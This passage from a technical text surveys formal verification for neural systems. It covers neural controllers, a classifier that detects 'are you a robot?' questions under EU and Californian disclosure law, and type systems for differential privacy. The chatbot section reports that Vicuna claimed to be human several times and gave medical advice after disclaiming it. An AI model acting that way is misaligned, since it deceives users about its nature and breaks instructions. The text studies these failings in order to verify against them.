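| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.25 | −1 to 1.25 |

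The calculated range grows even though the true range shrinks. Better tools track how the quantities depend on one another, but this takes more computation. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still describe scale as the central obstacle. Their tool adapts the branch-and-bound method of network verifiers to the combined system, with safety defined over a fixed number of steps. Daggitt and colleagues say the horizons of such tools rarely exceed a few hundred steps.

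No tool can remove the time limit for every system. *ReachNN* (2019) points out that determining which states a system with a neural controller can reach is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. Proofs are still possible for particular systems. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) gets guarantees for unlimited time by splitting the induction step into smaller checks and giving each to a suitable tool. In its case studies, this cut verification time from hours or a timeout to seconds. The method does not yet automatically generate candidate invariants, the conditions to carry from step to step.

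A proof that covered a hundred doses might be enough for this device, because a course of antibiotics ends. A time limit matters more for a cruise control, which has to be safe however long the trip is.

### Control envelopes and proofs joined by hand

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) had already combined a proof that the system stays safe for unlimited time with a separate proof about the network. The method starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines the permitted actions in each state. A proof in KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that mix program steps with differential equations, shows that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe. A verifier then checks that the network always chooses a permitted action.

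*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a deliberately simple example. A car must keep its position p above zero, and its controller sets the velocity v at least once every T seconds. The envelope permits any v for which p + T·v > 0. At 2 metres with T = 0.5 seconds, the car may move backwards at any speed below 4 metres per second. The network must therefore satisfy "if p > 0, then p + T·v > 0".

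Realistic envelopes are rarely linear. For example, a car that follows another needs a gap of at least v²/(2B), where v is its speed relative to the car in front and B is its maximum braking. Teuber and colleagues built a verifier for nonlinear conditions like this. It encloses each curve between straight lines, runs an ordinary network verifier, and tests the counterexamples against the exact formula.

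Teuber and colleagues compared their verifier with four reachability tools on a cruise-control network, trying between 4 and 12 configurations of each tool. One of the four, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds on 0.009% of the states, and the other three returned no verdict. Their verifier took 124 seconds to cover all the states they considered, for unlimited time. The 124 seconds do not include the human work of proving the envelope.

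They also checked networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 270 ReLU nodes, in encounters with intruder aircraft in level flight. The networks choose among nine advisories. The analysis considered every advisory except "clear of conflict" as the previous one, and found the networks safe after two and unsafe after six. In one counterexample, a network that had told the pilot to climb switched to advising a descent, and the aircraft came dangerously close to the intruder six seconds later.

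Daggitt and colleagues, whose co-authors now include Teuber, object that this method joins the two proofs on paper. Teuber and colleagues prove a general theorem that the two results together imply safety, but no prover checks the combined argument for a particular system. With Vehicle, the query and the axiom come from one file, and Rocq checks every step that uses the axiom. But the older method handles more kinds of conditions. Vehicle cannot yet use non-linear verifiers because those verifiers do not support the new version of VNN-LIB, so Daggitt and colleagues did not attempt the standard benchmarks for neural control systems. The medical device avoids this limit only because its exponentials reduce to constants.

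A safe envelope can also protect a system whose network nobody has verified. Prebet and colleagues describe monitors that check each action during operation and replace unsafe ones. For the medical device, a few lines of code could cap the dose at the permitted maximum. The system proof would then hold for any network that never returns a negative dose, and Marabou would not need to be in the trusted base. The drug model and the sensor would still have to be right. Prebet and colleagues consider verification more useful when there is no obvious fallback action, or when engineers want to find unsafe behaviour that a simulator does not reveal.

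## A chatbot that must admit it is a machine

The legal rule that a chatbot must not pass for a human has no measurable limit like the edge of a road in the car policy or a safe drug concentration in the medical device policy, so somebody has to turn its words into something a tool can check. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) tried this in *NLP Verification* for a network that recognises the question "Are you a robot?"

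### The rule in European and Californian law

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act applies to providers, roughly the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. They must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", according to the text in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. An exception applies when this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect".

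The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deferred only some of its duties, including the duty to put machine-readable marks on generated content. Under the provisional agreement described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. The duty to inform users is in force, and the law firm CMS puts the maximum fine at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) came out less than two weeks before the start date. They are not binding,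 but Stephenson Harwood, in its *EU AI Act Update*, expects them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

California's law is older and narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot to mislead a person online about its artificial identity. It applies only if the aim is to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot clearly and conspicuously is not liable. Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) gives the start date as 1 July 2019 and notes that the law exempts online platforms. A bill to amend it, *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

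Neither rule mentions a question from the user. A notice on the screen can satisfy both, and CMS recommends one for chatbots that handle customer queries. An ordinary program can guarantee such a notice with the refinement types from the start of this subject:

```
start : User -> {s : Session | noticeShown s}
reply : {s : Session | noticeShown s} -> Text -> Text
```

A program that tried to reply in a session without a notice would not compile, no matter which network wrote the replies. The types can't ensure that the notice is conspicuous or that anybody reads it.

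A user who overlooked the notice may still ask whether the chatbot is human, and a chatbot that then says yes would undo the notice's effect. In *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, Gros, Li and Yu (2021) put 100 versions of this question to systems then available. Amazon Alexa confirmed that it was not human in 15 cases and Google Assistant in 35. The research chatbot Blender did so in 8 cases, or in 43 when its settings described it as a chatbot.

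Casadio and colleagues therefore use the rule "admit it when asked". They argue that, to comply with disclosure laws, a chatbot must in theory recognise every question that asks whether it is a machine. This is stricter than either law, since a clear notice can be enough, but it gives them a property of a neural network to verify.

### Which sentences count as the question

People can ask whether they are talking to a machine in a practically unlimited number of ways. Gros and colleagues wrote a grammar that combines phrases, so two openings ("are you a", "am i talking to a") and six endings ("robot", "human" and so on) give 12 questions. They extended it with about 390 sentences from a survey of 34 people, and the full version can produce more than 100,000 questions. Of the 6,800 English sentences in their dataset, 2,720 are labeled positive, 3,400 negative and 680 ambiguous.

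| Sentence | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "are you a nice person?" | Positive | The user may believe the system is human |
| "are you a nice robot?" | Ambiguous | The user may already know |
| "if you are human, tell me your shoe size" | Ambiguous | The user is testing the system |
| "are you a mother?" | Negative | "I am a machine" would not fully answer it |

Casadio and colleagues' labelling guide covers more than 35 categories, and they accept that others could reasonably label some of them differently. They count ambiguous sentences as positive, reasoning that an unnecessary admission is only a nuisance, while a missing one may break the law.

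The grammar could itself serve as a filter, and it perfectly classifies the sentences it produced. But when Gros and colleagues collected 370 new sentences from 31 other people, it recognised only 47.6% of the positive ones. BERT, a language network with over 100 million weights, recognised 93.7%, but it confidently misclassified some plain cases such as "please tell me you are a person". A network is used here because the grammar, though easy to check, misses about half of the positive sentences people type.

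Casadio and colleagues also use a dataset of 1,417 medical queries, from forums such as Reddit's r/AskDocs, and 1,500 non-medical queries. A chatbot that recognises the medical queries can decline to give advice.

### From a sentence to a box of numbers

A network verifier needs a region of numbers, so a sentence has to become a point and its variants have to become a region around it. Casadio and colleagues do this in five steps:

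1. They generate variants of each positive sentence. Some contain typing errors ("Are you a robt?"), some have changed words, and some are complete rephrasings by a language model.
2. An embedding network, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into a vector, a list of numbers. It has learned to place sentences with similar meanings close together.
3. They draw the smallest box that contains the sentence and all its variants.
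4. They train a classifier on these boxes, searching each box for the worst point as in Vehicle's training for the car.
5. A verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the positive label.

With invented vectors of only two numbers, steps 2 and 3 might look like this:

| Sentence | Vector |
| --- | --- |
| Are you a robot? | (0.20, 0.70) |
| Are you a robt? | (0.30, 0.60) |
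| Are you robot a? | (0.25, 0.80) |

The box runs from 0.20 to 0.30 in one direction and from 0.60 to 0.80 in the other. It includes the corner (0.30, 0.80), although none of the three sentences is there. A shape that fit the points tightly would contain less empty space, but computing one in many dimensions takes far too long. Casadio and colleagues instead make the boxes smaller by rotating the axes to line up with the directions in which the sentences vary most.

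Their basic classifier takes 30 numbers as input and has 128 hidden nodes and two outputs. With only about 4,200 weights and biases, it is easily small enough for a verifier to handle. The smallest version of Sentence-BERT they use has 22 million weights, and the proof does not cover it. If an update to the embedding network moved "Are you a robot?" to a point outside its box, the proofs would still be valid but would no longer apply to that question.

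### Larger boxes and fewer proofs

A box helps only if it is small enough to verify and large enough to contain sentences that people might type. The table compares four kinds of region for the robot questions, before any training on them. The proofs come from ERAN, a verifier that calculates bounds and returns no answer if they are too loose.

| Region | Average volume | Regions proved | Variants inside any region |
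| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box around all questions, trimmed to exclude other sentences | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0% | 50.9% |
| A cube around each question, reaching 0.05 each way | 10⁻³⁰ | 0% | 38.5% |
| A box around each question and its word changes | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.8% | 47.7% |
| A cube around each question, reaching 0.005 each way | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 88.7% | 2.0% |

The volumes are so small because the cubes have 30 dimensions. A cube with sides of 0.1 has a volume of 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, and one with sides of 0.01 has a volume of 10⁻⁶⁰. The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain almost none of the variants.

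On both measures, the boxes around word changes do better than cubes of about the same volume, because they extend in the directions real sentences vary. Using Marabou, a more exact verifier, raises the share of these boxes proved to 11.7%, and training on them raises it to 45.1%. The classifier's accuracy on test sentences falls only from 93.6% to 92.4%.

The last column counts variants in all regions, proved or not. In one passage, Casadio and colleagues describe the 47.7% as lying inside verified boxes, but the verifier proved fewer than half of those boxes, even after training. Their later experiments count only variants inside proved boxes. In those experiments, each box surrounds a sentence and up to 16 variants, including rephrasings by the language model Vicuna, and Marabou is the verifier.

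| Dataset | Training | Boxes proved | Variants inside proved boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot questions | Ordinary | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| | On the boxes | 15.9% | 19.0% |
| | On the boxes, after filtering the variants | 21.9% | 21.7% |
| Medical queries | Ordinary | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| | On the boxes | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| | On the boxes, after filtering the variants | 73.5% | 70.6% |

The filter removes variants whose vectors point in a very different direction from the original sentence's vector. Medical queries are probably easier because most other queries are about unrelated subjects, whereas the robot dataset includes negative sentences chosen to share words with the positive ones.

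Casadio and colleagues treat the last column as an estimate of how many unseen sentences the proofs cover. But they define the boxes and the test variants with the same notation, which suggests that they tested each box on the same 16 variants they used to draw it. A box always contains the points used to draw it, so proving a fifth of the boxes would capture about a fifth of the variants. This would explain why the two columns are nearly equal in most rows. A fairer test would use questions from people who had no part in building the dataset, like the 370 sentences that the grammar failed on.

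The choice of verifier also affects the results. On one set of medical boxes, ERAN proved 57.4%, Marabou 82.2% and α,β-CROWN 88.4%. Elsewhere in the paper, Casadio and colleagues say that Marabou proved more than α,β-CROWN, but these figures contradict that. They contributed the verification competition's first language benchmark in 2024.

Training on the boxes has benefits that do not depend on the proofs. With filtered variants, the classifier recognised 98.9% of the robot questions in the test set, up from 91.3% with ordinary training. It also raised more false alarms, flagging about 17% of the other test sentences, many of which Gros and colleagues had chosen to be confusing.

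### Boxes without sentences and boxes with the wrong ones

The embedding gap is much wider here than for the car, where a formula converts metres into the network's inputs and back. No such formula exists for meaning. The embedding turns any sentence into a vector, but nobody can run it backwards to list the sentences whose vectors fall in a given box.

Casadio and colleagues warn that the smallest cubes may contain no sentences except the ones used to draw them, which would make an 88.7% success rate useless in practice. All the word-change boxes together fill only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the box that encloses the whole dataset. They may still be useful, because sentences are not spread evenly through the space, but their tiny share shows why a count of proved boxes is a poor measure of coverage.

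A box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning. One negative sentence in the robot dataset is "Are you a chump?", and its variant "You a chump" falls inside a box where Marabou proved that the classifier labels every point positive. The proof therefore guarantees that the classifier mistakes this insult for a question about the chatbot's identity. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error, and found it in three of the several hundred proved boxes for robot questions and in none for medical queries. The error does little harm when the chatbot only says "I am a machine" unnecessarily, but it could let a dangerous request through if a verified box were meant to contain only harmless ones.

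Mistakes can occur even before the sentences are embedded. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about identity. Two annotators each checked 50 of Vicuna's variants from the robot dataset and judged the label still correct for 78% and 70% of them. They often disagreed about individual sentences. A variant with the wrong meaning stretches the box towards sentences that don't belong in it, and the verifier then uses the stretched box as the specification.

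### From the filter's answer to an informed person

Marabou's result for one box B and a classifier N is:

for every vector v in B, N(v) = "question about identity".

The law requires that a person is informed. A proof about the classifier helps meet that requirement only if the user's message falls in a proved box, the surrounding program acts on the classifier's answer, and the user receives and understands a clear statement. Casadio and colleagues suggest placing the classifier in front of a large language model, so that a flagged message goes to a simple program with a fixed reply, but they leave building this system for future work.

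A program could handle messages that land in a box without the classifier. It would compare each vector with the limits of every box, which takes 60 comparisons per box for 30 numbers, and send the fixed reply whenever the vector is inside one. This would cover all the boxes, while Marabou could prove only about a fifth of them, but the extra boxes might cause more false alarms. The classifier is more useful for messages outside every box, where it has good test results but no proof.

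Much of the specification consists of choices that no tool checks. The middle column of this table lists the expertise each choice requires.

| Choice | Expertise | Decision in this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the law requires a notice, an honest answer or both | Lawyer | An honest answer |
| Which sentences ask about identity | Lawyer and linguist | Gros and colleagues' guide, with ambiguous sentences counted as questions |
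| Which variants keep the meaning | Linguist | Typing errors, word changes and Vicuna's rephrasings |
| Which embedding and which shape of region | Engineer | Sentence-BERT and rotated boxes |
| How many false alarms are acceptable | Lawyer and engineer | More false alarms in exchange for fewer missed questions |
| What the reply says and where it appears | Lawyer and engineer | Left open |

Researchers in computing and language technology made nearly all these decisions, although AISEC, which helped fund the study, had planned a tool for lawyers as well as engineers. A lawyer can review the guide to ambiguous sentences, but not a box described by 30 pairs of numbers.

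The decisions also leave out many real conversations. The dataset is in English, while the EU has 24 official languages. The classifier processes one message at a time, so it can't detect that "Well, are you?" is a question about identity if the word "robot" came up two messages earlier.

### Models that write their own replies

A proof about a filter does not cover what a generative model will write when a question gets past the filter. Casadio and colleagues instructed Vicuna directly to give a fixed answer whenever someone asked about its nature. It gave that answer to only 58% of such questions, and only 52% of the messages that received the answer were such questions. It claimed to be human at least five times. About 40% of the replies were missing because of technical errors, and Vicuna is far weaker than current models, so these figures don't show how a chatbot would behave in 2026.

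In the medical test, some replies contained the required statement that the model may not give medical advice, followed by medical advice. A contract that searched each reply for the required sentence would accept them. It would also accept "I am a large language model, but there is a real person typing this." A better model would not remove this problem. A proper postcondition would have to cover the meaning of the whole reply.

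A comparable theorem for a generative model would be something like "in every conversation where the user sincerely asks whether the model is a machine, every reply it can produce admits that it is and does not take this back". Neither "sincerely asks" nor "admits" has a formal definition. The theorem would also have to cover every sequence of words the model might produce, because most chatbots generate text partly at random.

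Existing guarantees for language models are much narrower. Casadio and colleagues' survey includes work from 2023 that used randomised smoothing on a network with around a billion weights. This method randomly changes the input many times and takes the most common answer. Its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and it covers the label the network gives a text after some words change, not a written reply. The 2026 certificates for GPT-2 cover only one next token, and Leoveanu-Condrei's 2025 contracts for whole replies cannot guarantee that the model complies. None of these results proves that a generative model will follow a disclosure rule.

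Developers can also put a filter after the model to block any reply in which the chatbot claims to be human. The filter would have to recognise "I'm a real person", "I grew up in Leeds" and every other way of making the claim, including claims spread over several messages. To verify the filter, engineers would again have to draw boxes around vectors, this time for the chatbot's sentences instead of the user's.

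## Private training: types that track differential privacy

A trained network can reveal information about the people whose records it was trained on. A policy that forbids this applies to the training program, so a type checker can prove that the program satisfies a formal version of the policy without examining the network, whatever its size.

### Differential privacy and sensitivity

No useful network can hide its training data completely, because its weights have to depend on that data. Differential privacy instead limits how much they depend on any one person. Let M be a training program that uses random numbers, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one person's data. Near, Darais and colleagues (2019), in *Duet*, give the standard definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

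Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

ε is the privacy loss, and δ is a small probability that the limit fails. Suppose that without Anna's scan in the data, training has a 10% chance of producing a network that is unusually confident about her scan. For ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so with her scan the chance is at most 16.5% plus δ. An attacker who sees such a network learns little about whether Anna's scan was in the data.

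The program has to add random noise because exact answers can reveal private information about individuals. In *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger*, Reed and Pierce (2010) give the example "How many patients at this hospital are over the age of 40?" Someone who knows the age of every patient except John Doe can work out from the exact count whether he is over 40.

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the calculation, which is the most its result can change when one person's data is added or removed. The count has a sensitivity of 1. The number of patients over 40 named John Doe also has a sensitivity of 1, and the same noise makes that answer useless, as intended. Multiplying the answer by 1,000 doesn't make it stand out, because the sensitivity also rises to 1,000 and the program must add 1,000 times as much noise.

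### Fuzz: counting the uses of a variable

Reed and Pierce designed Fuzz, a programming language whose type checker records how sensitive each expression is to each variable and combines these numbers by fixed rules.

| Expression | Sensitivity to x |
| --- | --- |
| `x` | 1 |
| A constant | 0 |
| `x + x` | 2 |
| A function of sensitivity 3 applied to `x + x` | 6 |
| `x * x` | Unlimited |

The rule for pairs shows why `x + x` counts twice. In the notation that Sannier uses in slides on Fuzz, slightly adapted, it reads:

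```
x :s A |- b : B        x :t A |- c : C
--------------------------------------
       x :(s+t) A |- (b, c) : B ⊗ C
```

The line `x :s A |- b : B` means that b has type B and sensitivity s to x. If the two statements above the bar hold, so does the one below it. A program that uses x in both halves of a pair therefore adds the two sensitivities. Type systems that count uses in this way are called linear.

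These numbers are meaningful only if every type has a definition of distance. The distance between two numbers is their difference, while `true` and `false` are infinitely far apart. The test "is x greater than zero?" therefore has unlimited sensitivity, since a tiny change in x can flip the answer. Sorting a list of numbers has a sensitivity of only 1. A small change may swap two items, but their values are equal when they swap, so the sorted list doesn't jump.

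Reed and Pierce summarise their soundness theorem as "Well-typed programs can't go too far", after Milner's slogan. If an expression has sensitivity r to an input and that input moves by s, the result moves by at most r × s. The noisy count looks like this:

```
over_40   : row -> bool
filter    : (row -> bool) -> db -o db
size      : db -o R
add_noise : R -o #R

query d = add_noise (size (filter over_40 d))
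```

The arrow `-o` marks a function with a sensitivity of 1, and `#R` is the type of a random number. Fuzz gives `query` the type `db -o #R`, which certifies that `query` is differentially private. The version of `query` printed in the paper leaves out `size`. Fuzz would reject that version because it passes a database to `add_noise`, which takes a number.

Fuzz cannot verify a program's privacy when a sensitivity depends on a value that is unknown before the program runs. *Linear Dependent Types for Differential Privacy* (Gaboardi, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2013) extends Fuzz with dependent types. In the resulting language, DFuzz, the type of a program that repeats a query k times can give its privacy loss as k × ε.

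### Duet: one language for sensitivity and one for privacy

Fuzz and DFuzz require δ to be 0, but private training normally uses Gaussian noise, which needs a δ above 0. Fuzz doubles the privacy loss when the input to a noise function becomes twice as sensitive, and this multiplication rule fails when δ is above 0. The general rule then doubles ε but multiplies δ by 2e^ε, and a program that follows it has to add much more noise than necessary.

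Near and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing Duet into two languages. The sensitivity language works like Fuzz and permits multiplication. The privacy language only adds up costs. A `gauss` expression connects them, and these are the main rules:

| Construct | Condition | Cost to the data x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `gauss[r, ε, δ] <x> { e }` | The sensitivity of e to x is at most r | (ε, δ) |
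| One private step after another | The steps cost (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂) | (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂) |
| `return e` | e uses x directly | Unlimited |
| `return e` | e uses only results that already contain noise | None |

Duet rejects `gauss[1, ε, δ] <x> { x + x }`, because the expression in braces has a sensitivity of 2. It accepts the same line with 2 in place of 1, and then adds twice as much noise.

Duet also tracks the privacy loss for each input separately. If a program adds noise once to data from one hospital and once to data from another, Duet computes a bound of (ε, δ) for each hospital's data. Two earlier type systems that allowed a δ above 0 would compute (2ε, 2δ) for both.

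### Type-checking one training step

The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows how to change the weights to increase the loss fastest. Ordinary training moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. A private version first clips the gradient for each person's record, which means shrinking it to length 1 if it is longer. It then adds up the clipped gradients and adds noise to the total. In simplified notation, one step is:

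```
step(theta, X) =
  gs    = for each row x of X: clip(gradient(theta, x))
  g     = sum(gs)
  noisy <- gauss[1, 0.5, 0.00001] <X> { g }
  return theta - rate * noisy
```

Here `theta` stands for the weights, `X` for the data with one row per person, and `rate` for the size of the step. The checker proceeds as follows:

1. The gradient of a deep network has no known limit, so its sensitivity to a person's row is unlimited.
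2. After `clip`, no row contributes a vector longer than 1.
3. Adding or removing one row therefore moves the sum `g` by at most 1.
4. The `gauss` line declares a limit of 1, so the checker accepts it and records a cost of (0.5, 0.00001) for `X`.
5. The last line uses only the noisy sum and the old weights, so it costs nothing more.

Without `clip`, step 4 would fail. If the last line used `g` instead of `noisy`, the privacy loss for `X` would be unlimited. The old weights are safe to use because they are either initial values that don't depend on the data or the result of an earlier private step.

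Duet adds noise to every number in the gradient. For a sensitivity Δ, its standard deviation is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With Δ = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the square root is about 4.85, so σ is about 9.7. The digit classifier from the section on StarChild has 101,770 weights and biases, so the noise vector's length would be about 9.7 × √101,770, or 3,100. If there were 60,000 training pictures and their clipped gradients all pointed the same way, the sum of the gradients could have a length of up to 60,000, and the noise might do little harm. With only 600 pictures, the sum's length could never exceed 600, so the noise would overwhelm it.

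The figure of 9.7 assumes that neighbouring data sets differ by one added or removed record. Near and colleagues instead compare data sets of equal size that differ in one record. Changing that record can reverse its clipped gradient and move the sum by 2, so the noise has to double. Their printed rule for clipped gradients still gives a sensitivity of 1, which appears to be half what their own definition requires.

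### The cost of many steps

Training reuses the same people's data over many steps. If each of 100 steps has a privacy loss of 0.5, simple addition gives a total of 50. Since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹, that total guarantees practically no privacy.

Simple addition is too pessimistic because it assumes that the noise is as revealing as possible at every step. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, a newer definition, measures the expected loss instead. De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, proved its main formulas in the theorem prover Lean, for noise in whole numbers. One step costs ρ = ½(Δ/σ)², these costs add up, and a total of ρ corresponds to

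ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

For σ = 9.7, each step adds about 0.0053 to the total, so 100 steps add 0.53. The formula gives ε = 0.53 + 4.95, or about 5.5.

| Steps | ε by simple addition | ε by the newer method, with δ = 10⁻⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 21 |

Both columns describe the same program with the same noise, and only the proven limit differs. The tighter limit lets a developer add less noise. To keep the total at ε = 0.5 over 100 steps, simple addition requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1,140, while the newer method requires about 97.

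Duet's loop rule for ordinary (ε, δ) accounting uses an older theorem, which gives a total of 2ε√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) for k steps, where δ′ is an extra failure probability. The theorem holds only for totals below 1, so it doesn't apply to this example. Duet also supports the newer definition. A programmer can use different definitions in different parts of a program and have the checker convert the results.

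Training on a random sample at each step also reduces the privacy loss, because each step then leaves out most people's data. Near and colleagues use a deliberately loose formula for readability, which gives a step on 600 randomly chosen pictures out of 60,000 a privacy loss of 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.01 instead of 0.5. However, the sum over fewer pictures is smaller and so harder to detect among the noise. Zero-concentrated privacy doesn't allow this reduction, so a programmer who samples needs one of Duet's other privacy definitions.

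### What Duet checked

Near and colleagues wrote nine private algorithms in Duet, including noisy gradient descent, gradient clipping for deep networks and the choice of training settings. The programs have between 21 and 125 lines, and the checker took less than 4 milliseconds on each. For several, Duet's privacy limits match those that experts had proved by hand. For the Frank–Wolfe method, which changes a single weight at each step, Duet's limit is better than the published one because it uses newer privacy accounting.

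These formulas contain logarithms and square roots, which SMT solvers usually don't support. Near and colleagues therefore wrote their own solver for inequalities. It always finishes, but it can fail to prove an inequality that is true.

A harmless-looking edit can also make the checker lose the privacy guarantee for the original data. This happens if a programmer clips the data once before the loop, instead of at every step, and stores the result in a variable `temp`, because the privacy loss is then assigned to `temp`. Duet solves this with a "box", a type that records how sensitive `temp` is to the original data, so that the loop can assign the privacy loss to the original data instead.

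Near and colleagues tested the accuracy of two of the algorithms on four data sets with 20 to 114 features. At the same privacy loss, the newer definitions gave clearly more accurate models. These data sets are small by deep learning standards. Users also have to rewrite their training code in Duet's own language.

DDuo (2021), by three of Duet's authors and a colleague, checks differential privacy while a program runs. Like DL Contract, it can therefore use values that are unknown beforehand, such as the number of rows in a file.

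### Why nobody has to inspect the weights

The definition of differential privacy applies to every set S of possible results, so it covers any weights that training might produce. Unlike a robustness proof, a privacy type remains valid when an engineer retrains the network, although each new training run on the same data adds to the total privacy loss.

The guarantee also holds whatever anyone does with the weights afterwards, provided they don't use the private data again. A company can quantise the network, publish it or let an attacker study it for years without increasing the privacy loss. The proof doesn't need to describe what the network computes, because clipping limits each person's influence even if the network is very large and its gradient has no useful mathematical properties.

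Clipping works only if each gradient depends on just one person's record and the current weights. Some networks contain layers that rescale each example using the average of its batch, so one extra person could change everyone's gradient and move the sum by far more than 1. Duet's gradient function takes one row at a time, which rules this out.

### An audit of a published claim

A correct proof about an algorithm doesn't guarantee that the program follows the algorithm. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) tested the code for a training method called backpropagation clipping. The method was reported to reach 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a privacy loss about 30 times lower than the state of the art.

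Tramèr and colleagues took one picture from the test set, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in its corner. They trained 100,000 networks with this picture in the data and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a network had been trained on the picture if its loss on the picture was below 2.64.

| Training data | Networks with a loss below 2.64 |
| --- | --- |
| With the picture | 4,922 |
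| Without the picture | 174 |

If ε were 0.21, the first number could be at most about e^0.21, or 1.23, times the second, but it was 28 times as large. After allowing generously for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

The cause was that the program divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it instead of after. Suppose a batch has four pictures and one of them has a gradient of length 8. Clipping the gradient to 1 and then dividing by 4 leaves a contribution of 0.25. The faulty program divided first, which gives 2, and then clipped this to 1, but it added only enough noise to hide a contribution of 0.25. The real batches had 4,096 pictures, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

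Stevens, Darais and Near, who helped develop backpropagation clipping, had also worked on Duet, so expertise alone does not prevent such mistakes. A type checker that derived the sensitivity from the order of these operations would have found 1 instead of 0.25 and rejected the program. But Duet treats gradient operations as trusted building blocks, and backpropagation clipping clips values inside them. To check this method, someone would first have had to write those operations out in Duet or add a correct rule for them.

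The audit trained over 250,000 networks in 50 hours on eight graphics cards. Training a thousand, which takes about eight hours on one card, would have been enough to disprove the claim with 99% confidence. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes a faster test that works with common privacy libraries and only doubles the computation needed for training. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) records one run of a program, separately tests each component that adds noise, and combines the measured losses. That result covers only the recorded path through the program and one pair of inputs. Audits find faults in the code that actually runs, including the parts that type checking doesn't verify, but an audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that the program is private.

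### Noise from a theorem prover

Near and colleagues' proof assumes that `gauss` adds perfect Gaussian noise. Real programs generate noise with floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have led to serious privacy breaches. Programs can also generate the random numbers incorrectly. *Tight Auditing* cites a correction to a JAX library example of private training. The example had reused a random key, which can make supposedly independent noise repeat.

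De Medeiros and colleagues removed much of this risk with SampCert, a library with more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean. It generates noise in whole numbers with exact arithmetic, and the proofs show that each value appears with exactly the right probability. Amazon Web Services uses the verified code in its privacy products. The proofs also made it safer to optimise the code. The team verified two ways of generating one type of noise, and the program uses whichever is faster for the amount required. The result runs faster than an earlier unverified implementation of the same method.

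SampCert also proves the rules that Fuzz and Duet assume, including that privacy losses add up. Its example is a private histogram, a table of how many records fall into each of n groups. The program adds enough noise to each count to limit its privacy loss to γ/n, so the whole table has a privacy loss of at most γ. The privacy proof takes fewer than 50 lines and works for more than one definition of privacy.

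The trusted base still includes Lean, the translation from Lean into executable code and the source of random bytes. De Medeiros and colleagues have not yet proved that the program's running time reveals nothing about the data. SampCert's noise functions work on whole-number results, while gradients are lists of fractions. To use these functions for training, a developer would have to round the gradients and show how much the rounding changes their sensitivity.

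### Choosing ε and δ

No tool can determine what privacy loss is acceptable. Near and colleagues give 0.1 to 10 as the typical range for ε, the bound on privacy loss. At 0.1, one person's data can make an outcome up to about 1.1 times as likely, and at 10, up to about 22,000 times. Programs at both ends of this range pass the same type check, so calling a program "differentially private" tells readers little unless ε is also given.

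The choice of δ matters too, because a program that published each person's complete record with probability 10⁻⁵ would satisfy the definition with δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 0. With 60,000 people in the data, it would expose 0.6 records on average. Near and colleagues give 1/n² as the typical δ for n records, which is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ here.

Someone also has to decide what counts as one person's data, because the type checker tracks privacy only per row. If each row holds one photograph and a patient has ten, the guarantee for the patient is much weaker than the one for a photograph. With δ = 0, the bound on privacy loss is ten times as large.

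Even a very small ε doesn't prevent a network from revealing facts about groups. If a network learns that a disease is common among miners, anyone who knows that a man is a miner can infer that he is more likely to have it. The network would have learned the same thing without his record, so this isn't a privacy loss under the definition of differential privacy.

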